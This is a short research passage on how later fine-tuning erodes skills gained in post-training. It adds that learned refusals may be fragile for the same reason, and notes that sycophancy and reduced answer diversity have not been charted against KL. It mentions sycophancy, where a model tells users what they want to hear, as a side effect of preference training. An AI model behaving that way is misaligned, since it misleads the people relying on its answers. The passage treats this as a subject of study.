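How easily a model loses a skill also depends on the kind of skill. Padmanabhan and colleagues compared how much each skill had improved in post-training with how much it declined in later fine-tuning. The correlation was between 0.83 and 0.98 in three models and 0.56 in a fourth. Instruction following, mathematics and programming had improved most and declined most, while skills that came mainly from pre-training hardly changed. Models also learn to refuse requests largely in post-training, so refusals may be fragile for the same reason, although this experiment didn't test them.

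Few studies appear to have plotted other side effects of preference training against KL. Sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and less varied answers are both common concerns, but no 2025 or 2026 study seems to have charted either across a range of measured KL values. Researchers could do this with checkpoints they already save, by testing each one for the behaviour and measuring its KL on prompts that tend to provoke that behaviour.
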